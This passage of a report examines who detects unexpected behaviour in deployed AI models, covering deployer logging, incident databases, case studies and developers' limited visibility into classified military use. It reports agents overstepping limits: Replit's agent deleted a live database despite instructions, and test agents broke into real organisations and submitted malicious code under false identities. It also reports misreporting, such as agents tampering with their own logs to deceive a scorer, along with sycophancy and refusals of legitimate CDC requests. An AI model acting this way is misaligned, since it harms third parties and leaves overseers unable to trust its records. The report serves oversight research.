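Resale through a cloud company also separates the records from the knowledge needed to interpret them. AWS staff who review a flagged conversation can suspend the customer's access to the model, but they did not train Claude and cannot retrain it. If they find a fault in the model itself, fixing it depends on their telling Anthropic.

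### Private hosting and open weights

Private hosting moves more of the system onto machines that the customer controls. Sometimes only the software around the model moves. With the self-hosted version of Anthropic's Managed Agents, for example, the customer stores the transcripts of the agents' work. In other cases the model itself moves, as with the Gemini models that Google supplies for disconnected networks, including military ones. The developer then depends on what the customer chooses to report.

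A customer can use an open-weight model without any contract with its developer. Some customers rent one from a cloud company, but that company may keep very few records of how they use it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, from the 30-day storage of flagged traffic that applies to OpenAI's other models. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for the open models it hosts.

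When a deployer runs the model on its own computers, the developer stores nothing, reads nothing and runs no checks. The deployer can add its own classifier, but nobody makes sure it does. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it has no list of the organisations still using the old one.

In return, the deployer controls when the model changes, so its engineers can rerun a failed request on exactly the same version. They can also read the model's internal activity, which an API customer never receives. A technically strong organisation could therefore investigate a fault more deeply in an open-weight model than in one it rents, but a small business with no machine-learning staff would gain very little.

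### What deployers can watch instead

The most basic record is the application log, in which the bank's own software can save every question, the accompanying document, the model's answer and what the clerk did next. This works even if the developer keeps nothing, but someone has to set it up. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a feature that writes requests and responses to the customer's own database. It is off by default, and Google tells customers who want zero data retention (ZDR) to leave it off. Anthropic has a tool that stores transcripts of some work sessions on employees' machines, for six years by default, but it does not capture sessions covered by ZDR. A bank that asks for ZDR to keep its data away from suppliers could therefore end up with no record of its own.

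Deployers can use tracing to record each step an agent takes: what the model received, which tool it used, what came back and how long it took. If an agent writes to a bank customer about an expired permit, the trace can show that the expiry date came from the model's reading of a scanned document rather than from the bank's database. Anthropic offers a trial feature that exports traces to a monitoring service of the customer's choice.

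A deployer can also have people check a random sample of answers. Suppose the bank's assistant handles 2,000 exchanges a day and an employee reads 20 of them. At five minutes each, that takes an hour and 40 minutes. If the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 10%, the employee should find about 60 errors in a month instead of 30, a difference that is hard to miss. But a fault that occurs once in 100,000 exchanges would appear in the sample about once every 14 years.

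That leaves complaints, which can reveal rare faults because the people affected do the checking. But these people often don't know a model was involved. A customer who is wrongly told that a permit has expired may complain about the bank or the clerk, and the bank may correct the date without asking how the error happened.

### One fault seen from two sides

Suppose the date fault occurs at random once in 100,000 exchanges, or about 100 times a day across a developer's ten million. The bank has 2,000 exchanges a day, so it should expect the fault about once every 50 days. In a 30-day month it has 60,000 exchanges, and the chance that none contains the fault is (1 − 1/100,000)^60,000, or about 55%. So the fault has about a 45% chance of occurring at the bank at least once in a month, and about a 12% chance of occurring twice or more. If the bank's staff notice only one wrong date in ten,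 the chance that they notice any in a given month falls to about 6%.

The developer's ten million exchanges could come from 5,000 customers the size of the bank. On a typical day, the 100 wrong dates would then be spread over about 99 organisations. Hardly any would see more than one, so each could reasonably treat its case as a one-off.

Real faults are often less evenly spread. This one would mostly affect organisations that handle European documents. If 50 of the 5,000 customers received all the wrong dates, each would see about two a day and would be much more likely to notice. The other 4,950 would see no sign of the fault until they started handling such documents.

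With 100 cases a day, the developer can establish a pattern if it keeps the conversations and thinks to look for misread dates. It knows how it trained the model and can test a correction. But it can't learn from the conversations alone what the mistakes led to. The bank can see the consequences but has too few cases to recognise a pattern.

The bank may also discover a problem after the developer has deleted its record of the conversation. Suppose the clerk checks the permit in December 2026, and the bank's software records its expiry date as 4 March 2027. In March the bank freezes the account, and the account holder protests that the permit is valid until 3 April. If the developer kept the conversation for 30 days, it deleted its copy in January. The bank may still have its own log and can send the developer the scan, the question and the answer, but only if it suspects the model rather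 than the clerk.

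## Who has noticed unexpected behaviour so far?

In most well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, people outside the developer noticed the problem first. Figures on who notices are scarce, and the clearest come from Microsoft.

### A count from Microsoft's cloud

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People raised 38.3% of the incidents in the company's generative AI services, such as the one that supplies OpenAI's models to businesses, and automated monitors raised the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people raised 13.7%.

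An incident here means a ticket in Microsoft's incident system recording that a service had broken or was performing badly, whether or not anyone was harmed. The sample contained hundreds of thousands of tickets that engineers had dealt with and that either belonged to an AI service or had a word such as "GPT" in the title. People raised 38.3% of these tickets, but some of those people were Microsoft's own engineers, so the share raised by customers was smaller.

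Most of these tickets probably had little to do with what a model wrote. In a smaller set of severe incidents that Chen and colleagues read closely, 49.8% were slow or failing services, 35.7% were failed deployments, and 14.5% were bad output, including malfunctioning content filters. They don't report what share of the bad output people caught, though they note that users often reported it. That share is probably higher than 38.3%, because monitors are likely to find failed requests easier to count than wrong answers.

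Some of the difference between AI and other services may have been temporary. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software. False alarms made up 11.0% of these monitors' alerts, against 3.8% for other services. Microsoft may well have improved the monitors since February 2024. But even with better monitors, these figures would leave out faults that nobody noticed, because the sample includes only faults with tickets.

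### Nine cases compared

Published accounts of individual failures give a better idea of what happens between a fault and its discovery. The last three cases in the table happened during tests of models' hacking skills, and the others in ordinary use.

| Case | Who noticed first | How long it took | Main evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-agreeable GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some testers before launch, then users | About three days from the start of the launch | Test results and user feedback |
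| Anthropic's three server faults, August 2025 | Users | About three weeks before a formal investigation | User reports and the history of software changes |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Users of X | Hours | Public posts and the changed system prompt |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Users of X and xAI | Hours, though the faulty change stayed live for about 16 | Public posts and the history of software changes |
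| Replit's deleted database, July 2025 | The customer | Soon after the deletion | The customer's chat with the agent |
| Espionage using Claude, September 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic gave no start date | Account activity |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Days; OpenAI made the connection about nine days after the break-in began | Security logs and agent transcripts |
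| Claude's break-ins during tests, from April 2026 | Nobody at the time | About three months | Stored transcripts |
| Agents in UK government tests, July 2026 | The testers' security team | Up to three days | Transcripts of the test runs |

### Failures that users noticed

OpenAI began releasing the over-agreeable GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Many of them shared screenshots of the model's flattery, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

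OpenAI had far more data about the update than any outsider did, but much of it was misleading. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to its training rewards. It now thinks this probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Counting the same votes after launch could easily have made the new model look like an improvement. Users whose anger the model had just endorsed may have been satisfied with the conversation, so the people most at risk from this fault were perhaps the least likely to report it.

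At Anthropic, users complained for weeks before the company could explain what they were seeing. The routing error described earlier began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Complaints began early that month and kept growing, and Anthropic began investigating in late August. New software on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic among its servers made the routing error much worse.

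The complaints seemed to contradict each other because each fault had different symptoms and the routing system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. Some people received a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

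The privacy controls mentioned earlier slowed the engineers' search for examples of bad answers, particularly when users had not submitted the conversations as feedback. A user who pressed the thumbs-down button therefore helped the engineers much more than one who complained on social media.

One of the faults was hard to reproduce even when engineers had an example. It came from a compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips, and it could make the model skip the most probable next word. The same prompt might fail once and work the next time, and the fault behaved differently when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic withdrew the change that had triggered the fault on 4 September for its Haiku 3.5 model, but only on 12 September for Opus 3, after noticing user reports that fitted the fault. Engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4,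 but withdrew the change there too as a precaution.

Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which might have revealed the routing error sooner. It also asked users to keep reporting problems. When Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, users again reported the decline.

Grok's failures in 2025 were much easier for outsiders to see, because xAI's chatbot answers posts on the social network X, where anyone can read its replies. On 14 May it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed within hours. xAI said the next day that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish its prompts and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems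 missed.

Less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, which had made Grok prone to repeating extremist views from the posts it was answering. The company said it had seen bad replies that morning, but the change stayed live for about 16 hours. In both cases users and journalists could collect the evidence without xAI's help.

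An agent's mistake can be obvious even when only one customer sees it. Replit sells a programming agent that builds and runs software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application when it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told it in the chat to make no more changes, but Replit's software did not enforce that instruction.

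When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had deleted the data and that the data could not be recovered. It had deleted the data, but Lemkin recovered it by restoring the database. A model's account of what it did can be a useful lead, but an investigator needs some other record to check it against. Lemkin posted the exchange on X. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

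### A spying campaign that the developer noticed

The main success for a developer's own monitoring was a case of misuse. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed the accounts involved and warned the affected organisations. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

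The group had pretended to be security testers and split the operation into small requests, many of which looked harmless on their own. Anthropic was well placed to detect this because the group was using Anthropic's service and the company was already looking for cyberattacks.

It is hard to judge from this case how good the monitoring was. Some of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic stopped them, and its account does not include a start date for the campaign. Outsiders cannot know how many similar campaigns Anthropic missed, and the company may not know either.

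### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AISI each found that models had acted against real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. The testers had given the models difficult hacking exercises and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so these cases are little guide to how often models do such things in ordinary use. They are still useful evidence about detection, since all three organisations had expert staff and kept detailed records of what the models did.

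OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed first, using security software in which a language model separates real warnings from routine noise. The company still did not know whose model had attacked it when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

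On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The company's investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. One of OpenAI's server names also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence, so each company had held part of the explanation.

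OpenAI could have acted earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were.

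In this case, somebody had recorded the signal and staff were free to look at it. The failure came later, when people had to recognise how serious the problem was and decide to stop the tests. More logging alone would probably not have helped much. OpenAI did not use its products' automated review system during the tests, but later ran it over some of the records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's Clem Delangue called analysing agents' logs a basic part of monitoring and wondered why leading developers were not doing it.

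Good records did make it possible to work out what had happened. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, which its staff analysed with AI agents in hours rather than days. They first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

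OpenAI also gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their researchers told Forlini that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions, mainly to deceive the program that scored the test. Investigators should therefore be cautious about any log that the system they are investigating could have edited.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, which prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. The search began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had noticed any of them at the time. The two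 victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed either.

One automated system had caught part of this. During a test, Claude uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public library of software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. The removal protected later users, but Anthropic did not learn of the incident until it searched its transcripts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models attacked real systems during tests.

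Agents at AISI attempted a cybersecurity exercise 122 times. In ten of those runs, they took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not expected them to use it this way.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then searched the transcripts with automated tools and had experts read them. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, and it had no monitor designed to watch this test as it ran. OpenAI's alert on 19 July also came from an ordinary security tool.

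People outside AISI helped prevent the worst outcome. An agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project under a false identity, and the project's maintainer refused to accept it. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several of the attempts had come close to succeeding. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against relying only on detection after the event (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

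### Why public databases cannot give a rate

We know about these nine cases because somebody made them public, so they are a poor guide to how often failures happen or who usually finds them. The public incident databases contain many more cases but have the same problem. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage them. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) also takes public submissions. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, which includes only an event that "becomes public", so even a harmful failure is excluded if it stays secret.

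*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a failure and a database entry. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm and recognise that AI was involved. A record has to survive and reach a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition.

Differences in pass rates compound across the filters. Suppose that 1,000 failures occur in consumer chatbots and another 1,000 in private business systems. If 90% of the chatbot failures pass each filter, about 531 will reach the database. If half of the business failures pass each filter, only about 16 will. The database would contain about 34 times as many chatbot failures as business failures.

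Existing incident collections are uneven. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 424 incidents in the United States in AIAAIC's data, or 46.9% of the total, and only 53 in China. In the AI Incident Database, Tesla was the most frequent deployer, with 39 incidents. Police and reporters tend to look into car crashes, but usually not bad answers from a bank's AI assistant.

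*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and almost all of those submitted come from English-language coverage. The number of news reports attached to an incident is a poor measure of the attention it received, because one prolific contributor often adds most of them. One such contributor described stopping when further articles added nothing new or when time ran out.

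Changes over time are no easier to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI can increase the number of reported incidents, while familiarity can make journalists less likely to cover each one. It suggests that under-reporting is the larger effect. Companies' own figures have a different bias, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations. For example, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 that it found only because it searched its old transcripts.

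Calculating a failure rate also requires data on how much people used each system. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. But OpenAI also has one of the most widely used chatbots and receives heavy press coverage, so the count does not show that its models fail more often than others.

Failures in closed settings may never enter the databases. The bank's misread date could stay in an internal complaints file, and secrecy rules could prevent anyone from disclosing the same error on a military network. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* mentions terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security reasons. If a database lists no failures on classified networks, that could mean there were none, nobody noticed them, or the people who noticed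 were not allowed to report them.

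## What can developers see of classified deployments?

Anthropic can see almost nothing of what the US military does with its models. We know this from a lawsuit that Anthropic filed in March 2026 against the Department of War (the name the US Defense Department has used since September 2025). The case revealed details that governments and their suppliers rarely publish. The fullest account is in a ruling of 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

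### How a model reaches a classified network

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A new model gets there roughly like this:

1. Anthropic trains the model and gives a finished copy to the department or to one of its main contractors.
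2. Cloud companies and the department test the model's security and behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback and requests.
3. If the model passes, the contractor or cloud company makes it available to the department's staff.
4. The copy then stays the same until somebody replaces it. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests.

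The staff's prompts do not go back to Anthropic, for good security reasons. A prompt might contain the position of a unit or the name of an informant. Even a routine question about when certain residence permits expire can reveal whose permits the unit is looking at. If a private company kept copies of the prompts, spies would have one more place to steal them from. A connection that carries logs out of a network could also give an attacker a way in. Because the department's copy of the model is fixed, the department also knows that its staff are using the same model it tested.

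A security clearance does not give a developer access to the prompts. After 18 months of vetting, the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance to support classified projects, but Anthropic still could not see how the department used Claude.

### What Anthropic can see of Claude Gov

Anthropic can detect some harmful activity on the commercial version of Claude as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records risk scores for prompts. According to the district court, the monitor cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic also cannot alter the model or shut it down once it is in use.

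Because this monitor scores prompts, it would probably not help with the misread date. If the logistics officer notices the mistake, the officer's unit has to report it to the contractor or the department, which then has to tell Anthropic. The model can't be corrected until a new version is ready and has gone through another round of tests.

Anthropic's limits on military use are also purely contractual, and it has no technical means of enforcing them. By January 2026 its terms for the department's suppliers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would select and attack targets by itself. If the department broke either prohibition, Anthropic would have to find out from a contractor, an official or the press.

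Anthropic told the court that, apart from the negotiations over usage limits, it had only ever received positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance. That may be because Claude Gov works very well, or because staff missed the model's mistakes or didn't report them. Anthropic has no records that would show which explanation is right.

Developers do learn of some problems. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial model. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model's use to the CDC's work. Refusals are easy to report because the user can see that the model has not done the task.

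Most of these facts come from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that it could not interfere with military systems. The government had an equally strong interest in showing the opposite and was in a good position to check. But it offered no evidence that Anthropic had any technical means of reaching a deployed model, and the court treated the lack of access as undisputed. The account is therefore more reliable than a company's blog post, though it covers only one developer.

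### OpenAI's account of its own arrangement

OpenAI describes a classified deployment in which the developer can see much more. It reached an agreement with the department on 27 February 2026, the day the government broke with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, never on equipment in the field, where they might control a weapon directly. OpenAI runs the safety classifiers and can update them. Some of its engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

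OpenAI says this will let it verify independently that nobody uses its technology for the three purposes it prohibits: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that rates citizens.

The post quotes several clauses of the contract, so the public can check part of this. The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that refer to existing laws and policies. A clause added on 2 March prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. But the quoted clauses cover only what the department may do with the models. None mentions classifiers, logs or what OpenAI's cleared staff may read, so the public has only OpenAI's description of those.

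Under that description, a researcher "in the loop" might read live conversations or might only give advice when an official asks for it. Running in the cloud doesn't establish what the developer can see either, since cloud companies were also involved in deploying Claude Gov. Monitoring depends on who receives the classifiers' results and whether that person can open the conversation that triggered an alert.

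Breaches of the red lines may also be hard for the classifiers to detect. A request to summarise phone records can look much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans, unless the classifier has information from outside the conversation.

A cleared engineer who found a fault would still have to explain it to the people who train the model, many of whom may lack clearances. This is easy for the misread date, because the engineer can invent a European permit, show that the model misreads its date, and send that example out. It is much harder if the fault appears only with classified material that nobody can imitate safely.

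The sharpest public criticism of OpenAI's arrangement comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, who called the planned safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff. He wrote the memo within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. It later leaked, and the government used it in the lawsuit. Amodei had obvious reasons to think badly of the deal and may not have known its details. OpenAI criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. The court record largely supports that criticism of Anthropic, although Anthropic also trains some restrictions into its models.

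OpenAI's post also does not cover all national security uses. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. Those agencies would need a new agreement, which might give OpenAI different visibility into their use, or none.

In May 2026 the department let more suppliers, including Google and xAI, onto its classified networks. Their contracts must include "any lawful use" language, which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered in January for every department contract for AI services. That language governs how the department may use a model and doesn't settle whether the developer can see the logs. OpenAI had asked the department to offer its terms to all AI companies, but this doesn't show that Google or xAI got the same monitoring arrangements as OpenAI. If the department runs Gemini on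 Google's air-gapped product, Google will see only what the department chooses to pass on.

### Why the department wants developers kept out

Hegseth objected mainly to what he called a "veto power" over military operations. At a meeting on 24 February he told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but the department had other suppliers who had never raised them. He demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk, which shut it out of the department's work.

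Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's risk assessment, feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account of the meeting is right, officers would understandably dislike the idea, because they might need an answer within minutes from a company executive who knew little about the operation and perhaps could not lawfully be told more.

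In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of a hearing on 30 July, Parloff (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, James Harlow, also mentioned Michael's doubts about whether Anthropic would safeguard classified details. Harlow complained that the company had made the contract dispute public.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the department's case that if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on, commanders can't plan on the system working when they need it. Thayer had filed a brief on the government's side, but the concern applies even to a well-meaning supplier, whose restrictions could still block the system at a critical moment.

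Anthropic replied that it knew its models better than the department did. In an email to Michael in January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department about military operations. The company had concluded from training and testing Claude that the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. That would be unexpected behaviour in the sense used here, and an official who had asked for something narrower might never notice it.

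Amodei's argument is sound but limited, because Anthropic has never seen how Claude handles the department's real prompts and so knows much less about failures that occur only in military work. As with the bank, the customer sees the consequences and the developer knows the model, so neither can easily explain a failure alone. Warnings can still reach the department without exposing any secrets. If the bank reports the date fault to Anthropic, for example, the company can tell the department about it.

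The two sides also agree that nobody can fully inspect a large model. Harlow told the court that the department can take a rifle apart to check how it was made but can't do the same with Claude, and argued that the department therefore has to be able to trust its supplier. This is an equally good argument for monitoring a model closely after delivery, whoever made it, because tests before approval will miss rare faults. If the developer can't monitor it, the government has to.

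One dispute shows how little the department wanted Anthropic to ask about the military's use of Claude. An Anthropic executive asked about a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas military operation, and Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the question to the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to the use, and nobody at Anthropic is known to have tried to stop it.

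The public record does not show what the executive wanted to know. At the July hearing, Parloff reports, Judge Rita Lin asked whether the executive might have been asking if it was a good idea to use Claude in that situation. Harlow replied that the record ruled this out and that company executives had no business questioning how and why the military uses their technology. In her ruling, however, Lin wrote that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the operation's legality or morality, or something else. The executive's purpose matters because a developer without logs can learn about failures only by asking people. If the department treats such questions as a threat, developers will probably ask fewer of them.

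### Observing, restricting and switching off

The dispute conflates three powers that a contract could grant a developer separately. The power to observe a deployment lets the developer read prompts, outputs or at least risk scores. The power to restrict it lets the developer prevent some uses through training, live filters or contract terms. The power to switch it off lets the developer disable a model that people are already using.

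| Power | Anthropic and Claude Gov | OpenAI, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Anthropic sees neither prompts nor risk scores | OpenAI runs classifiers and has cleared staff involved, but has not specified what they may read |
| Restrict | Anthropic can train limits into a model before delivery and write others into the contract | OpenAI can do the same, and can also update its classifiers during use |
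| Switch off | Anthropic has no technical means | OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it; the post describes no remote switch |

If OpenAI's account is accurate, the department has given it more influence over a live system than Anthropic ever had. The department said it feared that a developer might change how a system behaves during an operation. OpenAI could do that by updating a classifier if the classifier can block requests, which is unclear from OpenAI's post. The department may trust OpenAI more than Anthropic, or it may have agreed with OpenAI on limits to updates that neither side has published.

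Claude Gov's monitor can only record scores, which shows that observing does not require the power to intervene. The department could let a few cleared Anthropic employees read those scores inside a secure building, or give the job to a cleared outside inspector. Either option would leave some risk of leaks but give nobody a veto. To find faults such as the misread date, these readers would also need to see some of the answers, which is a much bigger request.

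A developer can also restrict a model without observing it, as Anthropic does when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. If the model refuses a legitimate military request, the developer will not know unless somebody complains, as happened with the CDC.

The department was most alarmed by the possibility that a developer could switch a model off, and its own experience shows why a sudden loss would be serious. After designating Anthropic a risk, the department allowed up to 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems. In late July it was still phasing them out and expected to finish by 30 September. Anthropic offered to help with the move to another supplier. The company could not cut the department off overnight, but it could decline to supply the next model, leaving the department with an ageing one.

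### How the courts treated Anthropic's lack of access

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. The law before the district court defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin set that designation aside on 27 August. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Anthropic's lack of access mattered because the department's risk assessment had relied heavily on the idea that the company could interfere with models already in use.

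Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued at the July hearing that the government had changed its reasoning once this idea failed. The government now stressed what Anthropic might do to a model before delivery. Harlow said each new version gave the company another chance to add a restriction without telling the department.

That argument was more successful in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. This law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, including its design, to deny or disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, two of the three judges upheld the designation. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

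Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The judges also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. So the appeals court found that the power to restrict a model before delivery was enough, without finding that Anthropic could see into classified systems or control them.

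Judge Karen Henderson dissented. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) summarises her view that Congress meant to stop deceptive and subversive acts. On that reading, a company that openly enforces the limits in its contract isn't manipulating anything. CCIA is a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case.

The litigation continues. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling as well.

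Neither court had to decide whether developers should see more of what their models do on classified networks, and Anthropic did not ask for that. One of Anthropic's best defences was that it could not see or change a deployed model. Other developers may well conclude that it is safer to see nothing. The law the appeals court applied also lists "extract data" among the acts that can make a supplier a risk, and the majority held that a supplier's good intentions make no difference. It would presumably be lawful for a developer to receive logs with the department's agreement, but a company that wants military contracts now has a reason not to ask for them.

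## Who inside government watches military and intelligence AI?

If a developer can't see how the military uses its model, someone in government has to notice the model's mistakes. Many US officials may look at some part of the record, but there is no sign of an office that combines their findings. The law firm Wiley pointed out in June that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents (*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, 2026).

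### From the operator to Congress

| Who | What they may see | What they publish about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, the staff who use a system | Their own questions and the model's answers | Nothing, as a rule |
| Commanders | Reports from their units and the results of operations | Totals, such as the number of strikes |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Activity on the AI platforms it runs for the department | Strategies, guidance and some figures on use |
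| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Department records needed to judge how systems perform | An annual report, mostly about tests |
| Department's inspector general | Almost any department record, though the secretary can stop an audit on national security grounds | Occasional audits, including one in 2022 of contracts for Project Maven, the department's main AI targeting programme |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | Most department records, but fewer from intelligence agencies | Audits of how the department lists, buys and staffs AI |
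| Armed services and intelligence committees in Congress | Closed briefings, and reports that the law requires | Bills, hearings and some reports |

The logistics officer with the misread permit date is the only person in this table who sees both the permit and the wrong answer. Most officers would probably correct the date and carry on. If this one complains, the unit's commander may hear about it, but a commander whose unit has seen the error only once has no more reason than the bank to suspect a pattern.

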